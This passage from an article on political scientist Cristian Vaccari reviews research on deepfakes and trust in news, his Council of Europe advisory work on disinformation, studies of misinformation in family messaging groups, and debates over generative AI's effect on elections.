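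They also allowed that lower trust might be healthy scepticism, which leads people to check where a story came from while still accepting accurate news. The trust question cannot distinguish this from cynicism, because readers who have learned to check sources and those who have given up on the news might both choose "A little".

### How others have used the finding

Vaccari and Chadwick measured trust in political news on social media, which is much narrower than trust in the news. The distinction soon caused a problem with their summary for the *Washington Post*. Chadwick complained on his blog that the newspaper's staff had changed the headline just before publication without asking them. He thought the new headline "somewhat misrepresents our findings", and advised people to ignore it and read the article. He did not say which words he objected to, but the article's web address still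 contains the phrase "all news media".

The British Government Office for Science's *Deepfakes and media literacy* (2025), which summarises a meeting of experts that Chadwick attended in March 2024, also goes beyond what the experiment tested. The notes, which are not government policy, cite the experiment and a later study for the claim that knowing about deepfakes can leave people confused, unsure and less trusting of institutions of all kinds, especially the media and government. But Vaccari and Chadwick tested the effect of watching a deepfake, not of knowing that deepfakes exist, and they did not ask about trust in government. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) likewise cite them for the possibility that deepfakes reduce trust in "news, media, and institutions".

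The experts were more cautious in their claims about elections. They saw no clear evidence that deepfakes were common in the UK or seriously threatened elections, or that disinformation of any kind had much effect on how people vote. This is compatible with the 2020 experiment, which included no questions about voting.

### Later tests

*You Won't Believe What They Just Said!* (Hameleers, van der Meer and Dobber, 2022) compared deepfakes with written disinformation, which Vaccari and Chadwick had not done, in an experiment with 1,244 people in the Netherlands. Participants found deepfakes less credible than authentic news on the same topic, and deepfakes were no more persuasive than disinformation in text. The disinformation mainly affected people who already tended to agree with its arguments. The researchers concluded that strong fears about deepfakes destabilising democracy were not completely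 justified.

Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, reached a more worrying result with 2,085 participants. Fake videos that suggested a scandal over sex, corruption or prejudice substantially damaged reputations, while text-only fakes did not. Dan used several different messages, so the result depends less on any one clip than the Obama experiment's did.

These findings may conflict less than they seem to, because persuading people of an argument is different from harming someone's reputation. A voter may doubt that a politician took a bribe and still think a little less of them after watching a video that appears to show it. If so, asking only whether the event took place, as Vaccari and Chadwick did, would miss some of the damage.

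Dan also found that journalists' fact checks reduced the harm. Vaccari and Chadwick had worried about whether fact-checkers could handle deepfakes. Fact-checkers usually check whether something a politician said is true, but with a possible deepfake they must first establish whether the politician said it at all. Dan's result is encouraging for people who see a fact check, but it leaves open how often journalists will finish one in time and whether it will reach the people who saw the fake.

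The idea that deepfakes do more harm through distrust than through deception has held up well. Hameleers, Van der Meer and Dobber (2025), in *How Far Can Political Deepfakes Credibly Deviate*, cite the 2020 experiment for the possibility that deepfakes indirectly cause distrust and confusion, though they say there is little evidence on how common or persuasive deepfakes are. AlgoSoc reports that experiments and field studies have since found lower trust after exposure to deepfakes, even in genuine news. These findings support the idea better than the 2020 experiment does, because in that experiment average trust hardly changed and nobody judged a genuine news story.

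John Twomey of University College Cork and colleagues examined tweets from 2022 about deepfakes and the Russian invasion of Ukraine. Scimex's *Deepfake threat already undermining trust in real war coverage* reports that much of the misinformation came from people who wrongly called real videos deepfakes. The researchers warned that current efforts to raise awareness of deepfakes could be undermining trust in legitimate news. Vaccari and Chadwick's educational video had the advantage of showing people exactly which recording was fake, whereas a general warning gives them a reason to doubt real recordings too.

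## Editing, policy advice and the move to Edinburgh, 2018 to 2026

While he was studying tabloids and deepfakes, Vaccari also became editor-in-chief of the *International Journal of Press/Politics*, which publishes research on the links between news media and politics. He held the post from 2018 to 2024. His first *Editorial* (2018) appeared online that December and in the journal's first issue of 2019, which is probably why some accounts date his editorship from 2019.

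Vaccari described his approach as a return to the "big tent" of the journal's founding editors, Marvin Kalb and Pippa Norris, according to the University of Leeds' *C.W. Anderson appointed Associate Editor of the International Journal of Press/Politics*. This meant publishing work from several disciplines and traditions. He also reformed the journal's governance and worked with three associate editors: Anderson, Sandra González-Bailón and Sophie Lecheler. At the time, the journal ranked 12th in communication by impact factor, a measure of how often researchers cite a journal's recent articles. The ranking used 2018 figures, so it mostly reflects the journal before he became editor.

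Vaccari was also programme chair and section chair of the American Political Science Association's Information Technology & Politics section in 2019–2020. He has served on the panel that assesses politics grants for Britain's Economic and Social Research Council. He is now vice chair of the International Communication Association's Political Communication Division and will become its chair in 2028.

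### Advice to the Council of Europe

Vaccari made a single appearance to give evidence to the House of Lords in 2019, but he spent much longer advising the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation in Strasbourg that is separate from the European Union. He was a co-rapporteur, one of the members who draft the text, for two of the Council's expert committees, according to *Prof. Cristian Vaccari*, a profile by the International Panel on the Information Environment.

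The first committee worked in 2020–21 and prepared the Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2022)13* (2022), on digital technologies and freedom of expression. Its main idea is that governments should regulate how platforms make decisions and mostly leave individual posts alone. A state may restrict illegal content but should look for milder responses to legal content that might still harm other people's rights. Instead of deleting a post, a platform can, for example, show it to fewer people, stop it from earning money, or add information from an authoritative source. A platform that restricts someone's speech should explain which rule it applied and offer an appeal.

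The case for this approach is that a government that can remove false posts could also remove true ones that embarrass ministers. But a platform could follow a fair and open procedure and still let a falsehood reach millions of people.

The committee also wanted platforms to share data on individual users with independent researchers, under privacy safeguards, and to have no say over what the researchers publish. Studies like *Outside the Bubble*, which relied on people's memories of what they had seen, show the need for such data, though academics also stand to gain from such a rule. In *How Council of Europe guidelines on managing the impact of digital technologies* (2022), Vaccari and two colleagues from the committee, Natali Helberger and Alexandra Borchardt, explained how the recommendation could complement the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms.

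The second committee dealt with the integrity of online information. At its first meeting, in March 2022, it chose Vaccari, Lecheler and the legal scholar Ronan Ó Fathaigh as rapporteurs, according to the Council of Europe's *Meeting report* (2022). Their work led to the Council of Europe's *Guidance Note on countering the spread of online mis- and disinformation* (2024), which a steering committee had adopted at the end of 2023. The note has three parts, on fact-checking, platform design and user empowerment.

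Because fact-checkers who depend on a platform's money have a reason to avoid criticizing it, the note recommends that independent bodies distribute funding from governments and companies. On platform design, it keeps the earlier emphasis on procedures and treats removing content as a last resort. The 2022 recommendation had largely reserved individual-level data for vetted researchers at universities, but the guidance note extends access to investigative journalists.

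In its explanatory memorandum, the committee also acknowledged that comprehensive data on the prevalence of disinformation are scarce, and that fear of false information can be as powerful as the information itself. The Council of Europe has since adopted a further recommendation, on online safety and the empowerment of users and content creators. It calls for a new generation of legal frameworks, according to Agence Europe's *Council of Europe advocates making users and creators of online content accountable*.

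### Correcting friends and family

One passage in the guidance note is close to Vaccari's research at the time. It recommends different advice for public platforms and private ones, where "challenging others for sharing inaccurate information may jeopardise intimate personal relationships".

Vaccari had been studying this problem with Andrew Chadwick, Natalie-Anne Hall and Brendan Lawson in personal messaging, which is private or small-group communication on services such as WhatsApp. In a 2022 report on Covid vaccines, Chadwick, Vaccari and Hall called the problem "the challenge of challenging everyday misinformation". A year later they examined whether conflict avoidance explains the spread of misinformation in these networks.

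Suppose an aunt posts a false claim about vaccines in the family group. A nephew who knows better can correct her in front of everyone, write to her privately or say nothing. Saying nothing avoids a quarrel, but the rest of the family may take his silence for agreement. On Twitter, the person who objects is often a stranger and risks little by speaking up.

In another 2023 article, the same three researchers asked whether "group rules" could reduce misinformation in personal messaging. A family might agree, for instance, that nobody posts health advice without giving its source. A nephew could then point to the rule, which is less personal than telling his aunt she is wrong. But somebody has to propose and enforce the rule, and a person who hates conflict may not want to do either.

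Platforms can offer less help in private chats than in public ones. WhatsApp cannot read its users' encrypted messages, so it is hard to attach a fact-check to a particular claim. More general warnings are possible, and in a 2023 report, *Beyond quick fixes*, Hall, Lawson, Vaccari and Chadwick studied how users make sense of them.

Two 2025 studies on the University of Edinburgh's list of Vaccari's publications deal with the cues that people use to judge a message. One of them, *Credibility as a double-edged sword*, by Vaccari, Chadwick, Hall and Lawson, examines how deceptive source misattribution affects people's ability to discern disinformation in personal messaging. Deceptive source misattribution means putting a source's name on something it did not publish. Trust in a broadcaster usually helps people tell its reporting from rumour, but it also makes messages forged in the broadcaster's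 name more believable.

The other study, by Michael Chan, Vaccari, Masahiro Yamamoto and J. Yi, compared how accuracy nudges and veracity labels affect whether people in different countries believe and share misleading news. An accuracy nudge reminds people to consider whether a story is true, while a veracity label shows whether it has been judged true. A nudge is easier to use in a private chat, because nobody has to check the story first.

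The distinction between believing and sharing matters because people sometimes share stories they do not believe, as the tabloid study found. Labelling a story false gives these people no new information, though it might embarrass them.

### Edinburgh and the question of AI in elections

The University of Edinburgh appointed Vaccari to the Chair in Future Governance, Public Policy, and Technology in September 2023. John Devaney, head of its School of Social and Political Science, said in his introduction to Vaccari's *Inaugural lecture* (2026) that the university was developing a degree in future governance at the Edinburgh Futures Institute and wanted a professor of politics to take responsibility for it. Vaccari now directs the programme, the MSc Future Governance.

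For the *Dazed* magazine article *Is AI really a threat to democracy?*, published soon after the move, James Greig (2024) asked Vaccari whether artificial intelligence would disrupt the many elections of 2024. Vaccari replied that campaigns, including disinformation campaigns, usually have small or negligible effects on voting unless an election is very close. He thought it "unlikely, albeit not impossible" that malicious use of AI would sway an election.

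If a fake recording moved one voter in 500 from one candidate to the other, the gap between them would change by about 0.4 percentage points, enough to decide only a few very close elections. Greig's article mentions an audio deepfake, released two days before Slovakia's 2023 parliamentary election, in which a party leader seemed to be plotting to rig the vote. He lost, but there is no evidence that the recording was the reason.

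Vaccari was more worried about trust. He told Greig that AI-generated fakes and alarmist news coverage of disinformation campaigns may reduce trust in news, satisfaction with democracy and confidence in election results. He thought the worst damage might be that citizens stop trusting one another to vote sensibly. He had researched the effects of such coverage himself, in a 2022 article with Andrew Ross and Chadwick on how news about the impact of Russian meddling can affect trust in American elections.

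In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) reviewed the evidence after the 2024 elections and concluded that people had overestimated generative AI's influence on the results. They argue that the alarming forecasts depend on AI producing more misinformation than reliable information, on that misinformation reaching people who are already overwhelmed with messages, and on it persuading them. They consider attention the main bottleneck. They also think that demand for misinformation matters more than supply, because the people who consume most of it tend to seek it out and could already find plenty.

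Their evidence on persuasion supports Vaccari's remark. They cite Kalla and Broockman, who combined 40 field experiments on American campaigns and found an average effect of zero on candidate choice in general elections. In another study, researchers showed about 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months and found minimal effects.

This is strong evidence about advertisements but weaker evidence about chatbots. Simon and Altay acknowledge that conversations with AI models can change people's opinions considerably, at least in experiments that pay people to take part. They argue that this kind of persuasion costs more than ordinary campaigning and that few people used AI for political news. Both were true in 2024 and early 2025, but either could change quickly. The difficulty of getting people's attention will probably last longer.

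Simon and Altay are less worried about trust than Vaccari is. They doubt that a flood of fakes would confuse people who rely on a few familiar news sources. But they also cite a meta-analysis by Pfänder and Altay, with more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries, which found that people are good at spotting false news but too sceptical of true news. If so, Vaccari has reason to worry more about lost trust than about deception, because more fakes, or more warnings about them, could make people even more reluctant to believe accurate reports.

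Since then, AI has become a much larger part of the work of Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity. The charity suspected AI involvement in four of the fact checks it published in November 2024 and in at least 27 by October 2025, according to Gulf Today's *AI deepfakes raise serious concerns for UK democracy* (2026). Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026), published in October, put AI-generated false content at nearly a quarter of everything the charity checks.

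The increase is good evidence that AI fakes have become more common among the claims that fact-checkers consider worth their time. The figure of a quarter applies only to fact checks, and can't be extended to everything people see, or even to the false claims they see. Fact-checkers never come across most of what people read and watch, and they choose claims that seem important, popular or possible to settle. A striking fake video may be all three. Full Fact also found that misleading uses of genuine information are still more common than outright fabrication.

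Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, produced with the University of Westminster, examined 112 AI-made or AI-altered items that circulated between January 2025 and March 2026. The researchers judged that 46 had a substantive potential to contribute to specific harms, such as unrest, fraud or damage to health, and that the other 66 had little or none. People in the UK saw the items tens of millions of times, roughly one view per inhabitant over 15 months. Total views of all AI fakes must be higher, because the sample was not exhaustive.

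### Auto-media

Simon and Altay argue that politicians' willingness to lie and break norms mattered far more in recent elections than AI did. Vaccari focused on similar conduct in a keynote in Bremen in October 2025, which the media scholar Axel Bruns (2025) summarised in *Combatting the Hollowing-Out of Democracy in the Digital Age*.

The keynote began with the hopes of 20 years earlier, when *Time* magazine celebrated "you", the internet user, on its cover. Vaccari argued that in the broadcast era a fairly uniform media elite had restrained politicians by deciding what to publish, how to present it and whom to punish for going too far. Platforms have weakened that elite. Politicians can now reach the public through social media, influencers and sympathetic outlets, and they lose less by insulting opponents or attacking minorities. They can also dismiss criticism as misinformation. In this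 account, platform owners and politicians who ignore democratic norms gain power.

Vaccari then described several ways in which citizens respond. One person can fit more than one description.

| Citizen | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Empowered | Learns about politics, speaks up and organises with others |
| Hobbyist | Follows politics as a drama, with much self-expression and little local work |
| Quantified | Leaves clicks and likes that politicians and platforms use for profiling |
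| Subversive | Spreads disinformation, trolls or attacks others |
| Manipulated | Believes falsehoods that fit existing views, often because of strong political engagement |
| Accidental | Comes across politics while online for something else, and sometimes acts on it |
| Distracted | Filters out political news, from overload or a preference for entertainment |
| Heroic | Stays informed and active while resisting distraction, manipulation and abuse |

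Vaccari thinks democracies increasingly depend on heroic efforts by citizens to keep public debate honest, because platforms, politicians and weakened news organisations no longer do enough. He thinks few people can keep this up, because it is exhausting, and he fears a widening division between political enthusiasts and people who avoid politics altogether.

He developed the argument in his inaugural lecture at Edinburgh in March 2026, *After social media*. He argued that social media have become so automated, individualized and exploitative that they need another name, and he calls them "auto-media". They offer users fewer opportunities for genuine engagement, and they shift responsibility for democratic norms from platforms, elites and institutions to citizens. Vaccari thinks they amplify existing political trends and may contribute to growing inequality in participation, but he does not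 claim that they cause democratic decline.

This view is gloomier than the one in *Outside the Bubble*, where he and Valeriani found that social media could narrow the gap between people who are interested in politics and those who are not. Both views can be right, because the book's surveys ended in 2018 and platforms have changed since. But showing that the gap has started to widen would take a similar survey of today's platforms.

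Vaccari's own research also gives a reason to doubt part of this history. In Italy at the time of his early studies, one coalition dominated television, so broadcasters were poorly placed to restrain the politicians they supported. The idea that a media elite restrained politicians may fit some countries much better than others.

According to Bruns, Vaccari also admitted that scholars often end up hoping for heroic citizens because they see few other solutions. The Council of Europe texts he helped to draft do offer some, asking platforms to explain their decisions and share their data. The 2022 recommendation also warns against "overburdening" users with the protection of their own rights. But the texts deal mainly with platforms, fact-checkers and users, and offer few ways to restrain a politician who has learned that insults and lies win attention.
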